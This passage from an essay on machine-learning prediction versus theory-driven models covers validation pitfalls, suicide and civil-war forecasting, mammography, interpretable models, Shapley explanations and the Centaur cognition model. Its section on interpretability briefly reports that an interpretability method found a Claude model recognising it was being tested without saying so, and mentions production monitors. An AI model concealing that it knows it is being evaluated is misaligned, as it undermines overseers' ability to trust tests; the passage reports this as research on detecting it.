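The mistake is in step 4, because 63.2% of the "new" people were already in the forest's training data. In 13.5% (0.368²) of the case and non-case pairs used to calculate the AUC, neither person was in the training data, and the forest ranks half of those pairs correctly by chance. In the other 86.5%, at least one person was in the training data. If the forest gives more extreme scores to people it was trained on, it ranks all of these pairs correctly. Its AUC in step 4 is then 0.865 + 0.068, or about 0.93. The estimated optimism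 is therefore only 0.07, and the "corrected" AUC is 0.93, even though the forest predicts no better than chance for people outside its training data.

A forest that memorised people imperfectly would score lower, but its score would still be inflated. A simulation in R-bloggers' *Part 6* ran these steps on 100 imaginary people with between 5 and 500 random features, and also got heavily inflated AUCs. The bias was much worse for random forests than for a penalised regression. An ordinary regression with a few inputs can't memorise individuals, so it gains little when the same people appear in both the training and test data. The method is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of model, because it is reasonably fair to the simple one and greatly overrates the flexible one. In a simulation and a reanalysis of real data, Jacobucci and colleagues found no advantage for machine learning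 over linear models once they validated both properly.

The inflation is smaller in very large datasets but doesn't disappear. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, fitted random forests to 9.6 million mental health visits, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide within 90 days, and then tested them on 3.75 million later visits. The AUC on the later visits was 0.81. The bootstrap had estimated 0.88, and cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one part of the data and fits the model to the rest, had estimated 0.83. The forests could not split the data into groups smaller than tens of thousands of visits, so they had little chance to memorise individual patients, which is probably why the bootstrap's error was 0.07 and not 0.4.

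### The brain-scan study

One of the 18 machine-learning studies in the pool has been retracted. In 2017, Just, Pan and colleagues reported 91% accuracy in telling young people with suicidal thoughts from those without. They recorded brain activity while 17 people in each group considered 30 words, some of them about death. At that accuracy, three of the 34 people were misclassified. If two were from one group and one from the other, the odds ratio is 120.

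The final model used only 6 of the 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, concluded that a stepwise search had chosen these by how well they separated the same 34 people later used to test the model. The study held out one person at a time when fitting the final model, but that person's data had already influenced the choice of words and regions.

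There are about 32 billion ways to choose 6 words from 30 and 5 regions from 25. Coin flips have about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of getting at least 31 of 34 people (91%) right. If every combination did no better than a coin, about 12,000 would still reach 91%. A stepwise search tries only a small fraction of the combinations, but it moves towards those that score well.

Verstynen and Körding reran the model with the choices removed:

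| Words | Brain regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 chosen | The 5 chosen | 91% |
| The 6 chosen | All | 65% |
| All 30 | The 5 chosen | 59% |
| All 30 | All | 41% |

Only the last version avoids the circularity. When they repeated the stepwise search themselves with a logistic regression, it picked one word ("vitality") and two regions, and accuracy was 32%, compared with 50% for guessing.

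The authors retracted the article in April 2023. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) reports that they confirmed, while revising their reply to Verstynen and Körding, that their method had tuned the features to that dataset. Verstynen had written to them about the problem three years earlier. Removing one small study would not change the pooled odds ratio much, but other studies of the period may have the same fault. Verstynen thinks many probably do, and nobody has rerun them.

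### What larger reviews have found since

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, excluding self-reported outcomes.

| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
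|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The two most impressive results, an AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, both come from case-control studies, which compare people who had the outcome with people who didn't. The two groups can be very easy to tell apart. For example, one Turkish study in the review compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy volunteers. Cohort studies follow everyone in a population, which is closer to what a hospital would have to do, and in those studies the sensitivity for self-harm was only 46%. More than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die had been classified as low risk.

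Spittal and colleagues also calculated how well a model would predict in other populations. They assumed a positive likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that people with the outcome are ten times as likely to be flagged as people without it. This ratio is slightly better than that of the pooled models. The positive predictive value would be 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01%. It would be 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group.

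Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and are no better than older risk scales. The first conclusion seriously weakens claims that the models are clinically useful, especially since the review generally took each study's best-performing model and judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. The models still did better than chance. In the cohort studies of suicide, they flagged about 5% of people and caught 45% of the suicides, around nine times as many as random flagging would. Their low positive predictive values come largely from the low base rate, and a theory-driven model with equal sensitivity and specificity would have the same problem. Whether a flag is worth acting on also depends on where a hospital sets the threshold and what it does in response.

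The pooled AUC of 0.69 for suicide may also be too low. A model with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have an AUC of 0.70 even if it ranked people at random within the flagged and unflagged groups. The different averages don't have to agree exactly, but an AUC of 0.69 would imply that the models provide no useful ranking beyond a single yes-or-no flag.

The comparison with older scales is indirect because Spittal and colleagues took the scales' accuracy from earlier reviews of different patients. The result also contradicts Schafer and colleagues less than it seems to, because a risk scale with many items is a much stronger benchmark than a single construct. A machine-learning model can easily outperform hopelessness alone and still only match a questionnaire that asks about hopelessness, past attempts, drinking and a dozen other things.

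Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. They reviewed 167 models, including conventional regressions, and found that only 14 had been externally validated, that is, tested on people from outside the original dataset. Across these tests the median AUC was 0.81, and they identified five models that predicted well. Two of the five, OxMIS and a model by Simon and colleagues, also had adequate calibration, meaning that about 2% of people given a 2% risk, for example, had the outcome. The Simon model is a penalised regression, so it's hardly evidence that suicide prediction needs a very flexible algorithm. Two members of the review team also helped to develop OxMIS. Because so few of the models had been tested externally, the good ones may not be typical.

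The cleanest way to compare the algorithms is to give them the same patients and the same inputs. In *Evaluating Machine Learning for Predicting Youth Suicidal Behavior Up to One Year*, O'Reilly, Fazel and colleagues did this for 34,528 young people who had used mental health services in Stockholm. The data included 209 predictors, from earlier diagnoses to family income and neighbourhood deprivation, and 284 cases of suicidal behaviour. The researchers expected machine learning to predict better, but a random forest had an AUC of 0.80 and a standard logistic regression 0.77, with confidence intervals that overlapped almost entirely. With so few cases, the study could not have detected a modest difference in either direction. The results are compatible with a small advantage for the forest, but not with one as large as 18.09 against 1.74.

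### Civil war: a result that depends on how one draws a curve

Conflict researchers have argued more directly about theory. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, a machine-learning method, predicted the start of civil wars far better than logistic regression. That advantage disappeared after other researchers fixed errors that had let information about the test cases into the training process.

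Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, then claimed that theory improved prediction. They predicted whether a civil war would begin in a country in the next one or six months, using a database of political events, such as protests, threats and arrests, that software had extracted from news reports. Their escalation model used about ten kinds of event that theories of escalation treat as important, including government repression and opposition demands. Other models used general summaries of cooperation and conflict, or the full set of more than a thousand event counts. All of the models were random forests, so the comparison was mainly between ways of choosing the inputs. By the definition used here, the escalation model is a hybrid. It had the highest AUC, and it also beat a model based on slowly changing characteristics of countries, such as income and population.

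In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) found several mistakes in Blair and Sambanis's analysis and argued that the result depended entirely on how AUC was calculated. AUC is the area under a curve that shows how sensitivity rises as a model flags more cases. With real data, the curve is a staircase that steps up once for each war. Blair and Sambanis had fitted a smooth curve to the staircase and measured the area under the smooth curve. When AUC was calculated from the staircase itself, several of the less theoretical models did better than the escalation model.

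Blair and Sambanis replied that smoothing was a legitimate choice, that the other criticisms were wrong or made no difference, and that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives across a range of measures. They still advised treating the value of theory for prediction as a hypothesis to test.

The area under the unsmoothed ROC curve exactly matches the pairwise definition of AUC, so Beger and colleagues seem to be right that it is the standard version. But neither ranking deserves much confidence. Civil wars rarely start, and if the test years contain ten, each accounts for a tenth of the curve's height, so one country can change a model's AUC by several hundredths. Since smoothing the curve changes which model scores higher, the fairest reading is a draw, which is still quite a good result for a model with ten inputs against one with over a thousand.

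### Aftershocks: a deep network against two numbers

Earthquake research offers a case with far more data. *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries et al., 2018) used more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks to predict where aftershocks would occur. Its neural network had six hidden layers and 13,451 adjustable numbers, and the 12 inputs described how the main shock had changed the stress in the rock at each location. On earthquakes held out for testing, the network's AUC was 0.85. The AUC was 0.58 for the traditional theory-based criterion, Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates whether the main shock has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping.

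Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, got about the same AUC as the deep network from a logistic regression with two adjustable parameters. Its only inputs were a location's distance from the rupture and how far the two sides of the fault had slipped on average. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks cluster near the rupture and that larger slips cause more of them, so this result weakens what had looked like a decisive win for deep learning over physics.

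So the network predicted better than one particular theory, but its results didn't require a network. DeVries and colleagues had themselves noticed that a few standard physical quantities, such as the maximum change in shear stress, each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in its predictions. The network may have been useful for discovery, since it drew attention to quantities that work much better than the Coulomb criterion, but as a test of prediction, the comparison mostly showed that the criterion was a weak baseline.

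### Life outcomes: 160 teams and a four-variable regression

Having many teams compete to predict outcomes that none of them can see can avoid both a weak baseline and hidden leaks from the test data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports such a competition, based on a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables covering birth to age 9, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

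The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four inputs that a subject expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or a similar measure, recorded at age 9.

The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than the four-variable benchmark. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. When one team was badly wrong about a family, the others were generally wrong about it too.

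Poor technique is an unlikely explanation, given how many people tried. Perhaps 2,000 training families are too few to learn from 13,000 variables, or the survey didn't measure what matters, or much of what happens to a family between a child's ninth and fifteenth birthdays can't be predicted from what came before. The last two would both count as noise in the bias and variance formula. The benchmark also used little theory. It worked because people's circumstances tend to persist, and somebody who knew the field could pick four variables that captured most of that persistence.

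### Mammograms: information that the theory never had

Breast cancer risk is a better case for learning from data. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, widely used by clinicians, estimates a woman's risk from factors such as age, family history, reproductive history and earlier biopsies. It combines results from epidemiology with a genetic model of inherited risk. Later versions can also include breast density, the proportion of dense tissue on a mammogram, but that measure reduces the whole image to one number.

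Yala and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Mammography-based Model for Improved Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, trained a neural network directly on mammogram images to predict which women would develop breast cancer within five years. The data were about 89,000 screening mammograms from some 40,000 women at one large hospital in Boston. The study tested all four models below on the same women.

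| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick | Risk factors, with weights set in advance | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | Risk factors, with weights fitted to the hospital's data | 0.67 |
| Image-only network | Mammogram | 0.68 |
| Hybrid network | Mammogram and risk factors | 0.70 |

The hybrid put 31% of the women who developed cancer in its top tenth of risk, compared with 18% for Tyrer-Cuzick, and was significantly better than both models without images. But a regression that simply refit the familiar risk factors to local data achieved more than half of the hybrid's improvement over Tyrer-Cuzick (0.05 out of 0.08). The image-only network was only 0.01 better than that regression. A reader who compared only the table's first and third rows would credit the images with a gain that the regression mostly achieved without them.

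The images still added predictive information that the risk factors lacked, and the approach has worked fairly well at other hospitals. In *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (2022), Yala and colleagues tested a successor called Mirai on about 129,000 mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries. Its concordance index, a version of AUC that accounts for the timing of cancers, was between 0.75 and 0.84. Some of that performance probably comes from identifying cancers already visible on the mammogram, which is closer to detection than prediction.

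A separate group found smaller gains in *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model for 5-year Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Arasu and colleagues, 2023). They tested five image-based algorithms, including Mirai, against an established risk-factor model that doctors use. The women had been screened in a Californian health system, and their mammograms showed no cancer at the time. The risk-factor model had an AUC of 0.61, and the algorithms ranged from 0.63 to 0.67. Combining the two did slightly better than either alone. The algorithms predicted better on women from a new health system, but only by 0.02 to 0.06, a smaller margin than in the suicide meta-analysis.

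### What separates the wins from the draws

The form of the inputs seems to matter a lot. A mammogram contains tissue patterns that nobody had turned into variables, so a network could find information that the risk-factor model lacked. The Swedish registers and the family survey contained ready-made variables, such as a diagnosis or a level of education. People had already decided what was worth recording, often because earlier research or theory pointed to it. An algorithm could only add curves and interactions among those variables, and these apparently helped little. Similarly, the aftershock network's 12 inputs were stresses that seismologists had already calculated.

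A model given raw inputs also needs enough cases to learn from. The direct network that Ophir and colleagues trained on Facebook posts also worked from something close to a raw signal, but it had few training users and predicted poorly. The suicide models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed had medians of 137 people with the outcome and 150 candidate predictors. In the previous section's worked example, a flexible model at that ratio would predict worse than almost any reasonable theory. Even with many cases, a flexible model may predict no better than a simple one if the relationship is simple, as in the aftershock data.

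The choice of baseline probably explains more of the reported gaps than either of these. Machine learning beat single constructs by a factor of ten in odds ratio, but it beat a regression with the same 209 inputs by only 0.03 in AUC. The aftershock network beat the Coulomb criterion by 0.27 in AUC, but its lead over a two-number model was about zero. To show that a gain comes from the algorithm and not from the extra inputs or the local data, a study needs a baseline that uses the theory's own variables with weights fitted to the same cases, as in the second row of the mammogram table.

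## What is lost when nobody can say why a model predicts what it does?

The comparisons so far covered only the models' accuracy. People who act on a prediction often want to understand it too, which can mean at least three things. They may want to follow the model's calculation well enough to work out its answer themselves. They may only want to know which inputs affected a single prediction, such as a patient's risk score. Or they may want to learn something about the world, such as whether asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

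A model can offer one of these without the others. A regression with four inputs is easy to follow, even if its weights reflect little more than how a hospital keeps its records. Nobody could follow the aftershock network's calculations, but it still led seismologists to better measures of stress.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate system that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

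The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that kept their death rate low.

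Testing the model on held-out patients could not have revealed this problem. The asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care, so treating asthma as protective made the predictions for them more accurate. Someone with enough medical knowledge to see that the rule was absurd had to read it.

Nobody could read the networks. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they dropped the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could fix this by changing one weight. The fault came from the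 data, and the readable models were safer only because people could find and correct it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that is flexible but still readable:

log-odds of death = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model roughly matched them. Much of its lead over the regression probably came from the curves. Medical experts had divided measurements such as age into clinically meaningful ranges for the regression, and the new model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it had to use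 the same ranges.

The new model's graph for asthma showed the same false protective effect, as did its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two effects in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana reports that the team believes the old network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. The rule-based system had produced no rules about either condition, so its rules could not have revealed the problem. Nobody checked the network itself, but the worry about undiscovered errors seems to have been justified.

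Whether the asthma pattern is an error also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know how many people will die under the care hospitals already give. It needs repair only if it will be used to guide decisions about that care.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

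Researchers can also keep the black box and compute an explanation for each prediction. A popular method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

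Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when it knows only the features in a set S and values from other people fill in the rest. With n features, the share that belongs to feature i is:

φᵢ = sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when the model learns feature i after those in S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over every order in which the model could learn the features. With two features there are only two orders:

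φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Suppose a model predicts these risks of death, and a quarter of patients fall into each cell:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 5% | 15% |
| 65 or over | 10% | 40% |

The average prediction is 17.5%. For a 70-year-old with low blood pressure, it is 40%, which is 22.5 points higher. The average prediction is 25% when only the age is known and 27.5% when only the blood pressure is known. The share for age is ½ × (25 − 17.5) + ½ × (40 − 27.5) = 10 points. The share for blood pressure is ½ × (27.5 − 17.5) + ½ × (40 − 25) = 12.5 points. The shares always add up to the full difference, here 22.5 points. The model adds extra risk when both features are present, and the formula splits that extra risk equally between them.

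With 46 features there are about 70 trillion possible sets, so software relies on samples or shortcuts. But the calculation works for any model, and it could have helped in the pneumonia project. Running it on the neural network for a few asthmatic patients would probably have given asthma a negative share.

### Correlated inputs

Even so, the answer can depend on how the software fills in the missing values. Urea and creatinine are blood measurements that both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose both are high in half of the patients and neither is high in the rest. Three models each start from a risk of 10%. One adds 20 points if urea is high, another adds 20 points if creatinine is high, and the third adds 10 points for each. The models make identical predictions for every patient, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of such data. For a patient with both high, each predicts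 30%, which is 10 points above the average prediction.

The software can fill in a missing value from any patient at random, or only from patients who match on the features it already knows. The shares then come out as follows:

| Model uses | Filled in at random | Filled in from matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urea only | Urea 10, creatinine 0 | Urea 5, creatinine 5 |
| Creatinine only | Urea 0, creatinine 10 | Urea 5, creatinine 5 |
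| Both | Urea 5, creatinine 5 | Urea 5, creatinine 5 |

Random filling correctly shows which input each model uses. But it relies on the model's predictions for patients with high urea and normal creatinine. No such patients exist in these data, so a flexible model could predict almost anything for them. Filling in from matching patients avoids this problem, but gives creatinine half the credit in a model that doesn't use it. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because "how much did creatinine matter?" has more than one meaning when the inputs are correlated.

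Psychological data are full of correlated inputs like these. People who score high on hopelessness tend to score high on depression and burdensomeness too, so a list of "top reasons" for a suicide-risk score may depend heavily on a default setting in the software. Under either setting, the list describes how the model uses its inputs, not why those inputs predict the outcome. Such a list could have shown that a network treated asthma as protective, but not that intensive care was the reason.

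### The case for readable models, and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against relying on explanations of black-box models at all. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people relying on it usually can't tell which.

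Rudin also denies that accuracy normally requires a black box, at least when the inputs are meaningful variables in a table. Many different models often predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The pneumonia results also fit this argument, as does the Swedish comparison in which a random forest barely improved on logistic regression.

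Rudin's argument makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but doesn't guarantee it. For raw images and text, nobody has found a simple model that comes close to a neural network's accuracy. It is hard to imagine a readable formula over the pixels of a mammogram, for example. For images, Rudin suggests building networks with readable steps inside, such as comparing parts of a new picture with typical examples. Concept bottleneck models follow a similar idea, first predicting named concepts and then using those to predict the outcome.

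A readable model can also be too large for anyone to follow in full. Caruana and colleagues fitted their readable type of model to 195,901 hospital patients with 3,956 features to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.783, almost the same as the 0.784 of an ensemble of decision trees and well above the 0.752 of logistic regression. But it had more than 4,000 terms, and to show that it was intelligible, the researchers presented the six largest for each of three patients. A doctor can still see exactly what raised one patient's risk, without the ambiguity of a Shapley value.

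*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports that seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing when it is badly wrong, seemingly because they have too much information to take in. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its output. Seeing the workings of a small model did make people better at working out what it would predict. These results are compatible with Rudin's argument, because a hospital can have specialists inspect a model before anyone uses it, as the pneumonia researchers did. But they suggest that showing the workings to every user doesn't replace that inspection.

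### Readable weights and causal stories

Theory-driven models can also mislead, because their inputs have names and weights and so look like causes. The data may not support that reading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma adds 5 percentage points to a pneumonia patient's risk of death and intensive care removes 15. Doctors send 80% of asthmatics to intensive care, but only 20% of other patients. A linear regression that includes asthma but not the type of care gives asthma a weight of:

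5 − 15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −4 points

The weight is easy to read, but its sign is wrong as a statement about the disease. Adding variables doesn't always help. In the trauma study mentioned earlier, burdensomeness was independently associated with suicide risk, but lack of belonging was not. Belonging may not matter, or people who don't belong may come to feel like a burden, which raises their risk. In the second case, lack of belonging would be a cause, but its weight would fall to about zero once burdensomeness was in the model. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, but only the second gives a reason to help people find company.

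Breiman also warned that when five variables are chosen from 30, many of the about 140,000 possible regressions usually fit almost equally well, although each suggests a different account of which variables matter.

Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that readers face the same temptation with their graphs, in which the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that retirement or a change in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. But they warn that the jumps could come from overfitting or from correlations with other variables, and that adding or removing a feature would change the graphs.

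People caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they believed. Nobody would have questioned a false weight that agreed with the theory. If researchers use a theory to choose the inputs, most of the weights will look sensible whether or not they reflect causes, so being able to read the model protects people less than it seems to.

### Reading the inside of a large network

A more ambitious approach, mechanistic interpretability, tries to break a trained network into parts that people can read and to work out how those parts produce its behaviour. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, long aimed mainly to understand networks fully in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful immediately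 or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training makes the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals, so the description has to carry real information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

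However, the training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy, not explicitly for being faithful or readable, so it could in principle reward wording that people misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

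Some researchers think the field gave up too early on understanding networks through their individual parts. In a famous early example, a neuron, one of a network's basic units, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same units. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of the units examined in one modern language model have one main function and that about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, finding that in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time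 or less.

But even if nearly every neuron is readable, a prediction depends on how thousands of them combine. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A glossary of a network's parts would help somebody who wants to know why it gave one patient a high risk score, but it wouldn't be enough to explain the score.

### Centaur

Psychology has a recent test of whether accurate prediction amounts to understanding. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model they intend as a step towards a single theory of the mind. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, including all 10,681,650 choices made by the 60,092 participants. They then took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, added 0.15% more parameters, and trained the added parameters to predict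 the participants' choices.

They held out a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with existing cognitive models, theory-driven formulas for particular tasks such as learning or choosing between gambles. Their measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made. Converted back into a typical probability (the geometric mean), the results are:

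| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, after training with two or with more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also beat the original Llama on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded from the training data. The widest gap in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the cognitive model barely beat the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

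Several groups of cognitive scientists have objected, mostly to how these results are interpreted. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nobody had tested Centaur severely, that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment, and that successful prediction is not explanation. Critics cited by Science (2025) noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond faster than any human. A theory of memory is supposed to explain why people can hold only a few digits in mind, so a model without that limit does not capture the main fact about the task, even if it predicts ordinary trials well.

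Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A theory of cognition rules out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes. Centaur could probably learn to predict either pattern if the training data contained it. Its success therefore shows that human choices contain regularities, which nobody doubted, but not which process produces them. Orr and colleagues still value the collected data and call the project's contributions "unquestionably positive".

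Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur mostly ignored the order and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
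- They removed everything except the sequence of keys that the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and doesn't truly understand the tasks. The results with the trial record left in are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because that record contains much of what the instructions explain, including the points each choice earned. It also shows that the person isn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor should ignore the false instruction to do so. The test with only key presses is stronger evidence. It suggests that part of Centaur's lead comes from habits in people's responses that have little to do with how they solve the task. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text, so it was also using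 the context, and Liu and Ding do not regard the general approach as invalid.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models other than Centaur a description of one of the experiments, without training them on people's choices. Some of them fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model shares the human mechanism because it matches human behaviour. If several differently built systems fit equally well, the fit can't show which of them, if any, works as people do.

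The original paper contains part of the reply. Orr and colleagues note that an early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition and that the published version is more modest. Binz and colleagues now leave turning the model into a theory to future research, and they give an example of how the model might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested a rule: people pick the product with more positive ratings, and in a tie they follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned the rule into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule still left out a good deal of predictable behaviour.

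The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies brought the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and the revised model can be stated in a sentence. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers see how much the rule left unexplained and where to look, although they didn't supply the explanation. This answers the critics better than Centaur's accuracy does. Since the researchers revised the rule after seeing where it failed, a new group of participants would be a fairer test of whether the revision describes how people choose.

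## Can an accurate model be measuring the wrong thing?

The asthma rule was right about which patients had died but wrong about which ones needed hospital care. Any model, readable or not, can have this problem, because its accuracy measures how well it predicts the label, and the label is usually only a stand-in for what people care about. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. For predictive models, *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* describes it as a match between the label and the construct researchers intend to predict. The inputs also matter, because a model can predict the label correctly from evidence unrelated to the construct.

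A high test score can't establish construct validity. Researchers usually set aside part of one dataset for testing, so the test cases have the same kind of label as the training cases, with the same flaws. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of r with the label, and the label has a correlation of s with the construct. The correlation between the predictions and the construct can then be anything between these limits:

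rs ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]

If r is 0.8 and s is 0.6, the model's correlation with the construct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The same test result is compatible with a model that tracks the construct almost perfectly and with one that is unrelated to it. A larger test set would only make the estimate of r more precise.

### Labels that come from posts

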